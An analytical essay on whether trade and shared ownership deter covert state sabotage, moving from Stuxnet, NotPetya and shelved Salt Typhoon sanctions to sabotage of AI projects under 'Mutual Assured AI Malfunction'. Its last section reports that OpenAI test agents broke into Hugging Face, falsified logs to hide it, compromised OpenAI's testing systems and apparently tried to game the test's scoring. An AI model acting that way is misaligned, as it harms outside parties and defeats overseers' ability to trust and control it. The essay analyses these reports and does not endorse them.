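A government considering sabotage against a trading partner has to guess whether it will lose trade as a result. It will lose trade only if the victim notices that the damage was deliberate, identifies the sponsor, and decides that an economic penalty is worth the cost to itself. In the condition for deterrence, p covers the first two steps, and r is the share of the relationship that the victim then cuts.

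A penalty becomes unlikely if the victim often fails to recognise sabotage, identify the sponsor or impose a penalty. Suppose a victim recognises half of the sabotage it suffers, identifies the sponsor in 60% of those cases, and imposes an economic penalty on a fifth of the sponsors it identifies. Only 6% of attacks would then lead to a penalty. If the penalty were a tenth of an economic relationship worth 100, the attacker's expected loss per attack would be 0.6.

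### Sabotage that looks like failure

Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz for about two years before anyone recognised it. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) reports that, from around 2008, staff saw centrifuges repeatedly spin out of control and explode. A failure rate of up to 10% was normal, but at Natanz it may have been above 20%. The virus altered the centrifuges' speed and sent the operators false readings that showed nothing wrong.

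Iranian officials couldn't tell whether bad parts, poor engineering or sabotage was causing the centrifuge failures. They shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired scientists. The attackers had hoped for this. One participant later said the intent was that "the failures should make them feel they were stupid". The attackers also kept the damage gradual, because destroying everything at once would have made the cause easier to work out.

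Iran learned of the Stuxnet attack on its Natanz nuclear facility by accident. A coding error let the virus spread to computers outside the country, and security experts in Belarus found it in 2010. Its makers had programmed it to stop and delete itself in 2012. If it had stayed inside Natanz until then, Iran might never have known that it had an attacker to punish.

Vićić and colleagues argue that the doubt was itself harmful and mattered more than the broken machines. In their model, a rival threatens a government with sanctions unless it gives up a project. The government doesn't know its chance of success and judges it from the project's results, which a hidden attack makes worse. Because the government suspects that its rival might be capable of such an attack, it adjusts its estimate upwards, but it can't be sure how much to adjust it.

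Suppose that success is worth 100 and the sanctions would cost 30. If sabotage were impossible, the government would give up any project with less than a 30% chance of success. Now suppose that an attack halves the apparent chance, and the government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is attacking. A project with a true chance of 50% then appears to have a 25% chance. The government adjusts this to 30% (25% × 1.2), which is the threshold for giving up. The attack therefore makes the government abandon projects with true chances between 30% and 50%.

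The advantage almost disappears once the government expects sabotage. If it is 90% sure that its rival is attacking, it gives up only on projects with less than about a 32% chance of success. But if the rival stopped, the government would wrongly discount its genuine failures and continue any project with more than about a 16% chance. The rival may therefore keep paying for sabotage just to avoid encouraging the government.

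The model also implies that a country that depends heavily on its rival's trade may be a better target for this kind of sabotage, because it is easier to hurt with sanctions. Doubt leads a government to give up only if continuing costs it something. If the sanctions cost 10 instead of 30, the same attack (with the government 20% suspicious) raises the point of giving up from 10% to about 17%, a much smaller gain than when they cost 30.

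Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal, though they accept that nobody can know what would have happened without it. Iran was also under heavy sanctions, which could explain the talks on their own. They have more direct evidence of what happened after Stuxnet was exposed. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, Iran immediately blamed Israel, whose defence minister replied that not every event in Iran was Israel's doing. So a victim that has discovered sabotage is harder to fool, but it may also blame a rival for a real accident. Between trading partners, a false accusation could damage trade even when there had been no attack.

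### Identifying the sponsor

To attribute a cyberattack, investigators usually start by comparing what the intruder left behind, such as its code, the servers it contacted and the passwords it used, with evidence from earlier cases. This may link the attack to a known group. Linking the group to a government generally takes more evidence, such as an intercepted message, a human source, or an operator's careless use of a personal account. A security company can do much of the early work but rarely has the intelligence needed to identify the government.

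The amount of evidence needed to punish an attack depends on who must be convinced. A president may need only a confident briefing from the intelligence services to complain in private. Allies will want to see some of the evidence before they join in sanctions, and a criminal court will want all of it. Companies that would lose business, and the ministers who speak for them, have good reason to ask for more. Costlier penalties therefore tend to need wider agreement, but the evidence that would produce that agreement may be too secret to share.

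In a 2020 model of imperfect attribution that Vićić and colleagues cite, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky find that a victim can weaken deterrence by waiting for too much certainty about who attacked it. They also find that if one country becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from other potential attackers, who then attack more too.

The NotPetya malware struck on 27 June 2017. It spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, but its victims had no working way to recover their files. They knew at once that they had been attacked, but the attacker could have been a criminal gang. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within four days. The United States and Britain followed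 on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack.

Investigation took up only part of those eight months. In January 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had concluded with high confidence by November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Ukraine, which was already fighting Russian-backed forces, needed less persuading and had less to lose by publicly blaming Russia.

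In the SolarWinds espionage operation, hackers hid a way into customers' networks in software updates that the American company began sending out in March 2020. Nobody noticed until FireEye, a security company, found that it had been hacked and made the operation public in December. American agencies said in January 2021 that the hackers were probably Russian. The White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April, four months after the discovery and about thirteen months after the first corrupted update.

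Investigators don't always agree on which agency carried out an attack, even when they agree on the country. The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026) reports that when Britain and the European Union announced sanctions in July 2026, officials blamed the sabotage of Poland's energy grid in late 2025 on Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. Dragos had linked the attackers to Russian military intelligence. The difference would matter to a prosecutor, but it would hardly matter to a government deciding whether to cut trade with Russia, because both agencies belong to the Russian state.

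These delays are short compared with the 23 years it took to hold Germany responsible for Black Tom. Identifying the sponsor of a large, widely noticed attack now seems to take months. But such attacks attract the most investigators, and a few spoiled experiments in one laboratory would attract far fewer.

### What victims did next

Even after naming the sponsor of an attack, victims have mostly punished particular people and organisations and left ordinary trade alone. The American figures below cover trade in goods in the year of the attack, except China's, which is for 2025, when Washington reportedly shelved its sanctions.

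| Operation | Type | Victim's trade with the accused country | Economic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Sabotage | Iran traded almost nothing with the United States or Israel | None of any significance |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Sabotage | US–Russia: about $24 billion | US sanctions on 19 people and five organisations, partly for election interference |
| SolarWinds, found in 2020 | Espionage | US–Russia: about $22 billion | US sanctions on six technology companies and a ban on American banks buying newly issued Russian government bonds, partly for other acts |
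| Salt Typhoon, found in 2024 | Espionage | US–China: about $414 billion | US sanctions on one company in January 2025; wider sanctions reportedly shelved |
| Poland's energy grid, 2025 | Sabotage | EU–Russia: already down by about three quarters since 2021 | EU and British sanctions on 24 people and organisations, partly for other acts |

In April 2011 an Iranian general accused the United States and Israel of creating the Stuxnet virus, and demanded an explanation from Siemens, the German company whose control systems it had attacked. Iran had no trade to withhold from the two countries it blamed, so putting pressure on a supplier, itself a victim of the attack, was about the only economic response available.

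The American response to Russia suggests that dependence isn't the only reason victims hold back from economic punishment. Russia accounted for less than 1% of American trade in goods, so Washington could have cut much of that trade at little cost to itself, but it didn't after either NotPetya or SolarWinds. Western governments cut trade with Russia on a large scale only after the open invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Czech decision to exclude Rosatom from a reactor contract after the Vrbětice explosion was unusual because it cost Russia a major piece of business. In the deterrence condition, r has been close to zero for hidden attacks, even between countries that trade little.

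Dependence may still explain why some victims don't impose even the narrow penalties. SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon were both large espionage campaigns against the United States, the first by Russia and the second by China. The Biden administration responded to SolarWinds with measures that affected Russia's government borrowing. It responded to Salt Typhoon by sanctioning a single company, and the United States trades nearly twenty times as much with China as with Russia. Two cases can't settle the question, but what happened next in the Chinese case gives more direct evidence.

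### The sanctions Washington shelved

On 3 December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to avoid derailing the trade truce. According to Firstpost, current and former officials told the newspaper that the plan had been "put on hold" and would also have covered contractors the ministry allegedly used. The administration would also not impose major new export controls on China. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House did not immediately respond.

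Trump and Xi had struck the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington agreed not to impose 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and Beijing agreed to hold off on a licensing system for rare earth and magnet exports, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). Benzinga's *US Reportedly Pauses Salt-Typhoon Sanctions On China, Shelves New Export Controls* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that American strategy had shifted towards keeping relations stable for now.

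The official replies neither confirmed nor denied the report. In Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025), a Treasury spokesperson declined to comment on the pause. Another American official said the administration wanted mutually beneficial trade with China without compromising national and economic security. So the evidence for the motive is anonymous, but it comes from several officials and fits the administration's other decisions in the same months.

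The danger in sanctioning the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese spy agency, was that Beijing would respond by restricting rare earths. The sanctions alone would hardly have reduced trade, because the ministry does not sell goods to the United States. Suppose sanctions would bring the United States a benefit of 3 by discouraging later intrusions, and would do it no direct harm. If there is a 10% chance that China retaliates and causes a loss of 50, the expected loss is 5, which is more than the benefit, so Washington does better to do nothing.

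Economic ties can therefore deter the victim from punishing an attack, just as they are supposed to deter the attack itself. An attacker that recognizes this has less to fear. The attacker in the earlier example expected to lose 5 from retaliation. If it believed that a victim who identified it had only a one in five chance of responding, it would expect to lose 1.

The volume of trade may matter less here than control of a few essential goods. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. IANS's *China extends suspension of 24 pc tariffs on US imports, port fees* (2026) cites IMF figures showing that Chinese exports to the United States fell 22% between February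 2025 and January 2026, while American exports to China fell 25%. If the *Financial Times* was right, the United States felt unable to punish China even though the two countries were trading less.

One objection is that Salt Typhoon was spying for national security, which the United States also does and has never treated as forbidden, and that the United States might respond more harshly if China damaged something. A harsher response seems likely after a blackout, because the public would demand action. It seems much less likely after sabotage that only a few officials know about, since they could keep quiet to protect a trade deal without being questioned.

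### Defences put on hold

In February 2026 Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported that the administration had also shelved several technology measures ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for April. The measures included a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for data centres. Proposed bans on TP-Link routers, on the American internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile, and on Chinese electric trucks and buses were also on hold.

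These measures were mostly defences rather than punishments. Two of Alper's sources said the aim was to stop Beijing from exploiting sensitive American data and from getting deep enough into connected systems to sabotage critical infrastructure. If that is right, the truce could both lower the penalty an attacker expects and raise the expected benefit, because it left open routes by which an attack might succeed. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, found it ironic that the United States was trying to escape China's hold over rare earths while letting Beijing gain new leverage in telecoms, data centres and electric vehicles.

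The Commerce Department replied that it was using its powers against security risks from foreign technology and would continue to. The Chinese embassy said Beijing opposed turning trade and technology into political weapons. TP-Link said it was an independent American company and any suggestion of foreign control was false. The White House and the Chinese telecoms companies didn't respond.

The truce may not be the whole explanation. Two sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge, had been slow to advance the measures for much of 2025, saying he needed approval from the White House and the commerce secretary. But after the October truce, according to two sources, leaders told the office that polices foreign technology to concentrate on Iran and Russia. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought it made sense to shelve such measures while seeking stability.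 She said China's willingness to use its leverage over rare earths "ties the president's hands".

Critics thought the restraint would invite more hacking. CNAS's *America’s Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* (2025) argues that dropping the sanctions sent the wrong message to Beijing and to the American allies that Chinese hackers also target. The argument is plausible, but Chinese hackers were already active when Washington was threatening sanctions and raising tariffs, so it is hard to attribute any increase to the decision.

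### What became of the truce

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to extend the trade truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, and China formally extended its side on 9 November. It kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended and left a 10% tariff in place, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). It also extended its waivers on exports of certain critical minerals and continued to suspend port fees on American ships and restrictions on 27 American companies. Washington continued to suspend its measures against Chinese shipping and a rule extending export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, Global Times' *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports.

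The published American complaint about Chinese conduct concerned trade. The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, pressed China to keep its promises on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals. Later in November the administration proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and threatened to double it if talks collapsed. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* cites an American official who said the higher rate could apply if Beijing didn't comply with the trade deal. Washington was still willing to threaten China with serious economic harm, but over farm purchases and minerals. As with the 2018 tariffs, China couldn't avoid the penalty by giving up hacking alone.

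The truce also held up better than the December 2025 decision might suggest. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies over AI secrets stolen from Google. Beijing called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press report *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). But it extended the truce three weeks later. In November, just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. China warned of countermeasures, then kept its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony suspended until 27 January. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip rules could test the détente.

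Washington may therefore have exaggerated the risk of sanctioning the ministry. Or Beijing may tolerate penalties on a start-up and its investors that it wouldn't tolerate on its main civilian intelligence service. Either way, a victim's fear of losing trade can protect an attacker even if the attacker would not have retaliated.

The Google case also suggests how a victim might limit its own discretion over punishment. Linwei Ding, an insider, took more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 and later founded a company in Shanghai. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that a law signed in January 2023 requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may not buy significant amounts of the five sanctioned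 companies' shares or debt. A penalty required by law is harder to trade away in a negotiation, although officials still decide whom to list and when, and in this case they acted more than three years after the theft ended. The law also covers only theft of secrets, so it would not apply to a foreign government that damaged a company's work without stealing anything.

### Costs that trade data miss

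A victim that leaves trade alone may still punish the attacker in other ways. Matt Pearl of the think tank CSIS told Axios that besides sanctions, indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber strikes all remained available. He added that earlier administrations had also toned down their actions against China during economic negotiations. On this view, the sanctions were shelved because negotiations were under way, though Pearl thought it would be unfortunate if the pause became more than a short-term tactic.

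The United States and its allies did use some of these tools against China around the time of the truce. In August 2025 American agencies joined Britain and others in naming three Chinese companies linked to Salt Typhoon, so Axios slightly overstates the case in saying that the administration had made no public response. That December the UK government sanctioned two companies, I-Soon and Integrity Tech, as examples of the private industry that supports Chinese state hacking. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the QTFY group's internet domains. In November an American jury convicted the technology company Huawei of stealing trade secrets, as The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026) reports. These measures would not show up as a fall in trade, but they may still restrain hackers, as the 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers seems to have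 done.

Cyber retaliation can also be expensive. From late 2011 to 2013, hackers flooded the websites of major American banks with traffic, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over the attacks. Many observers saw the attacks as a response to Stuxnet and to sanctions. If so, the United States did suffer some economic harm for sabotaging Iran, even though Iran had no trade with it to cut off.

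The costs a victim imposes on its attacker don't come from interdependence, since Iran could impose them without being an American trading partner. A victim that fears for its trade may also hold back from imposing them.

Secret responses are especially hard to assess. Before the Biden administration announced its response to SolarWinds, its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that some of the measures would be unseen. American officials could have privately warned China over Salt Typhoon or secretly disrupted the hackers' systems. If they did, Beijing knows that the operation had consequences, but other governments considering something similar see only that sanctions never came.

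## Would economic ties protect AI projects from sabotage?

A government that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project can see how little economic punishment earlier attackers suffered. It may also have a stronger motive than they had. Some people expect that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost everything) will be able to dominate all the others. A country that fears a rival will do this may not care much about lost exports.

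### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would disable a rival's AI project before the rival could use it to dominate them, and that the threat of this could deter anyone from seeking such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War expectation that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because neither would survive it.

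Suppose country A begins a rushed programme to build superintelligence. If A keeps control of the AI, it can dictate terms to country B, and if A loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. Either way, B has good reason to sabotage the programme. If A expects the sabotage to succeed, rushing is a waste of money. B faces the same threat from A, so both go more slowly and neither has to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks on data centres, with physical attacks as a last resort. Covert interference is attractive because it can pass for an ordinary technical failure. To keep this system of deterrence stable, they want governments to make the ladder clear to each other, build large data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection to show that ordinary AI work isn't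 a bid for dominance.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if the threat of sabotage is credible, while trade and cross-ownership are supposed to make sabotage unattractive. If state B would lose a lot of money by sabotaging state A's AI project, A might rush ahead because it believes B won't act. A government that wants to deter both sabotage and a rush to build AI therefore has to accept weaker deterrence of each.

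Computer security raises a similar conflict. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that under a regime like MAIM, AI companies would need security strong enough to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt their work. Foreign shareholders would presumably want the strongest security possible.

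### Doubts about MAIM

MAIM depends on governments seeing how close their rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A government may sabotage a harmless project if it overestimates its rival's progress, or act too late if it underestimates that progress.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is stronger. Hidden cyberattacks make this worse, because a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. If this is right, covert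 sabotage could make war more likely even if it slows an AI project.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear war would destroy a country, but a company whose training run is spoiled loses only some time and money. If it has kept good copies of its work, it can start again with better defences. The saboteur may then have to attack repeatedly, and each attack gives investigators more evidence.

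Timing is another problem. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argues that MAIM needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. The paper compares MAIM with an older proposal for an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That proposal assumes that outsiders can monitor AI progress up to some level and interrupt it there, before anyone builds an AI smarter than humans.

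Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, think AI projects are probably highly visible and vulnerable to sabotage at present, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change, and rate the risk of war under a regime like MAIM as high. They judge MAIM against a much more ambitious alternative that they would prefer, an internationally coordinated halt to advanced AI development.

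A mathematical objection comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares a nuclear standoff with a race to build AGI. In the nuclear case, a first strike costs I to mount and disarms the rival with probability π, which wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D. Striking first pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 120 to justify striking first. If D rises to 300, it must be worth more than 320. A worse war therefore makes striking first less attractive, because a country that waits can expect to survive.

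In the AGI race, the equivalent of a "first strike" is building AGI before the rival does. A country that waits gets almost nothing if its rival succeeds, and suffers the same disaster as its rival if the rival loses control of the AI. The usual logic of deterrence fails here because making that disaster worse doesn't make waiting safer.

Shared ownership is a limited deterrent for the same reason. Sharing in the damage restrains an attacker only if it could avoid the loss by holding back. A government that owns a fifth of a foreign AI company, but expects the company's success to end its own independence, won't count on receiving dividends, so its stake gives it little reason to hold back.

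The model's assumption that the winner of the race completely dominates everyone else is open to doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether AGI would bring such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues mention two reasons it might not: opponents may find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and spies may copy the winner's technology before the lead matters.

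In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone designs a regime around them, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. This is a fair answer to people who simply dislike the idea of deterrence, but it is less convincing to those who think governments won't see the danger in time.

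Another approach is to give rivals less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could do this, on the grounds that a preventive war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging even for the United States. Shared ownership could help if it convinced rivals that they would benefit from American AI. Barnett and Scher list benefit sharing among the measures that might help countries move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement.

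### How much would an attacker lose?

Economic ties deter covert sabotage if the attacker expects to lose more from its share of the damage and from trade lost to retaliation than it expects to gain. For AI projects, most of these factors currently favour the attacker.

A spoiled training run may set one company back by months while its customers keep using its older models. Shops, banks and factories in both countries would hardly be affected. Nye thought entanglement might not prevent this kind of small, precise attack.

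How much of this damage reaches the attacker depends on the kind of tie. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of link between organisations, including supply, investment, ownership and partnership. An owner loses money when the company's value falls. A supplier might lose future orders if the company fails, but its income could rise if the company has to repeat the work and buys more chips or rents more computers to do it.

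Dependence on shared chip factories protects the factories much better than it protects the AI companies that use them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how chipmaking depends on a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced lithography machines and TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, so no country or company in the chain is fully independent. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), buyers can't switch suppliers quickly, and changing chips may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers. A government that wrecked a major chip factory could therefore badly hurt its own industry. But an AI company that is training a model already has its chips, so a government could ruin the training run without damaging the factory.

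Export controls weaken even the protection that economic ties give chip factories. The less access China has to the most advanced chips, the less it would lose if their production stopped.

Sharing cloud services with an attacker's companies also protects a whole data centre better than it protects one customer's training run, because the attacker may be able to damage the run without disrupting those companies.

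The countries that depend most on foreign AI may not be the most likely attackers. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), American and Chinese developers made the fifty highest-ranked AI models, and the two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. Nearly everyone else uses their models through cloud services. A smaller country that sabotaged an American company might lose a service its own hospitals and ministries rely on. China would risk less because it has its own models.

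Retaliation is unlikely if the victim never recognises the attack. Engineers who find that a new model performs badly will first suspect their data, their code or their equipment, much as Iranian staff blamed themselves for the damage from Stuxnet. Even if they discover sabotage and identify the sponsor, their government may be unwilling to risk a trade deal because one company lost months of work.

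The benefit of sabotage could be very large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table to describe how supporters of racing see the world. In it, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both countries race and 0 if only its rival does. They warn that only the order of these scores matters, but the order is enough to explain why sabotage is tempting. A country that can't keep up, but can stop its rival by sabotage, moves from its worst outcome to its second best, before subtracting any downsides of the sabotage itself.

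A government may also prefer to leave a rival's AI project alone and steal the finished model. If it can copy the model, it benefits from the rival's spending on training, and sabotage would only damage what it plans to take. Making models very hard to steal would remove this reason for restraint, so an AI company that does this may give rivals more reason to sabotage its models, unless it protects its training runs equally well.

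### The same attack with and without a stake

In this invented example, a foreign AI company is worth $1 trillion. Sabotage would delay its next model and reduce the company's value by $40 billion, while the attacker's AI companies would gain $6 billion. The attacker does $100 billion of trade with the victim's country. It expects a 10% chance that investigators will identify it, in which case the victim's country would cut that trade by a tenth. The expected loss from retaliation is therefore $1 billion.

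| Case | Loss on shares | Expected loss from retaliation | Total cost | Benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | The attack pays |
| 20% stake | 8 | 1 | 9 | 6 | Ties deter the attack |
| 20% stake and fear of domination | 8 | 1 | 9 | 26 | The attack pays |

An attacker with no stake in the project makes a net gain of 5. With a 20% stake, the cap Bostrom suggests for any one country, the attacker would lose more than it gains, even though the victim will probably never find out who did it. The smallest stake that would make the attack a net loss is 12.5%.

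In the last row, the attacker also fears that the project will let its rival dominate it, and it counts domination as a loss of 1,000. If the delay reduces the chance of domination by two percentage points, the benefit of sabotage rises by 20. Losses on its shares would then deter the attacker only if it owned more than 62.5% of the company.

So the stake prevents sabotage for commercial gain, but it prevents sabotage out of fear only if the fear is worth less than 3. This may partly reconcile shared ownership with MAIM, because the stake raises the point at which sabotage becomes worthwhile but leaves the threat believable against a project that looks decisive. The stake would help more if it also reduced the fear, for example because the attacker trusted that it would get its part of the profits.

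The example overstates the deterrent effect of shared ownership in some ways. A shareholder who expects the company to recover may not count the whole fall in value as a loss. A government planning sabotage could also sell its shares beforehand, though a sudden sale by a foreign state fund would look suspicious later. If the government expects its rival to seize the shares in the next crisis, it will already have written off much of their value. The officials who plan the attack may not know or care about the shares. And as with Nord Stream's joint ownership, a stake restrains only the countries that hold one.

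### What has happened to AI developers so far

As of November 2026, no state has been publicly shown to have sabotaged an AI developer. The public record contains proven theft, alleged spying, alleged copying of models, and at least one disruption whose sponsor is unknown.

The best-established case is Linwei Ding's theft from Google, which led to the American sanctions of October 2026. In January 2026 an American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Unlike theft of trade secrets, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. The verdict doesn't establish that Beijing sent Ding. Google's systems also kept working despite the theft.

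On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A court filing says he had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge remains an allegation, and none of this establishes that the Saudi government directed him. If the charge is true, it is another sign that business contacts don't prevent spying.

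OpenAI may have been easy to spy on. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff had warned about lax security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Anyone who could see the company's code could also see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 a senior executive reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work. The same access would also help a saboteur, but the reports are about information that people could take.

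Suppliers can also give saboteurs a way in. Zvi reports in *AI #192*, an October 2026 newsletter, that security testers got into the workplace messaging system of Anthropic, another leading American developer, through flaws in other companies' products. The testers did no major damage, but real attackers might have used the same flaws.

AI companies also accuse competitors of copying their models by distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude. Zvi reports another large case of fraudulent distillation,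 through a flaw in OpenAI's programming interface that has since been fixed. These accusations come mainly from the companies that say they were harmed, and they are against rival companies rather than governments.

A company that distills a rival's AI model, training its own model on the rival's outputs, has a small economic reason not to sabotage the rival, because it needs the rival's model to keep running. If Anthropic's service went down for a month, a company distilling Claude would lose access to the outputs it was training on. Blocking that company's accounts protects Claude from being copied, but also removes this reason for restraint.

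The reported incident closest to sabotage involved DeepSeek, which said on 27 January 2025 that "large-scale malicious attacks" had forced it to limit new registrations. Its app was becoming very popular in the United States at the time. The Chinese security company QAX later traced some of the attacks to American internet addresses. That is weak evidence of American government involvement, since attackers anywhere can route traffic through machines in the United States. The motive could have been commercial, criminal or political. Flooding a public service also slows an AI project much less than damaging its training would.

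Sabotage of an AI developer could have happened without anyone noticing, especially if it looked like a disappointing training run. Even if none has happened, we can't credit economic ties with preventing it, because we don't know whether any government seriously considered an attack.

### Is an AI model commercial or military?

The 2015 pledge covered theft meant to help companies but not spying for national security. That distinction was already hard to apply to aircraft parts. It would be much harder to apply to an AI model, because the same model can write advertisements and analyse satellite photographs.

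American AI companies have also become military suppliers. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites contracts worth up to $200 million that the US Defense Department awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Chinese agency that stole a model from one of them could plausibly say it wanted to understand an American military system. If it then passed the model to a Chinese company, the United States would probably need inside information to prove that helping the company had been the purpose from the start.

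The pledge applies even less clearly to distillation. A company that distills a model by paying for an account and breaking the terms of service gets answers the seller meant to sell, though for another use. This may not count as theft, and a government could easily claim not to know about it.

A rule against certain acts might last longer than one that depends on their purpose. For example, two governments could promise not to alter or disable each other's civilian AI systems for any reason. Investigators would still have to find the damage and identify the sponsor, but they wouldn't have to prove what the sponsor wanted. However, the promise would forbid the sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on, so a government that regards sabotage as its last protection against domination would be unlikely to sign it, or to keep it in a crisis.

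### When the attacker may be an accident

Since the summer of 2026, a victim of sabotage has had to consider that an AI system may have attacked it without any human intending it to. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, including by using other computers. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scoring them.

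OpenAI didn't immediately know that its own agents were responsible. By its account, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July. Before then, OpenAI could have honestly denied responsibility and been wrong.

The agents had also compromised OpenAI's own testing systems weeks earlier, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Reveals AI Agents Turned on Its Own Testing Environment* (2026). Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and alleged that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The alleged incidents in testing need not have involved outside victims.

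These incidents make attribution harder, because investigators could mistake an AI agent's actions for a foreign government's, or the reverse. Before 2026, falsified logs were a sign of a skilled human trying to avoid detection. Now they could also come from an AI agent that nobody told to attack. If a training run fails after someone has tampered with the records, the company has to consider its own AI agents, another company's agents and a foreign intelligence service as possible culprits.

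A state could use the confusion as an excuse. If investigators traced an attack to an AI agent at a company in its territory, the state could express regret and blame a faulty test. The excuse might be partly true. A government could send an AI agent to copy files and find that it had damaged them as well, much as spies may have cut off Syria's internet by mistake in 2012.

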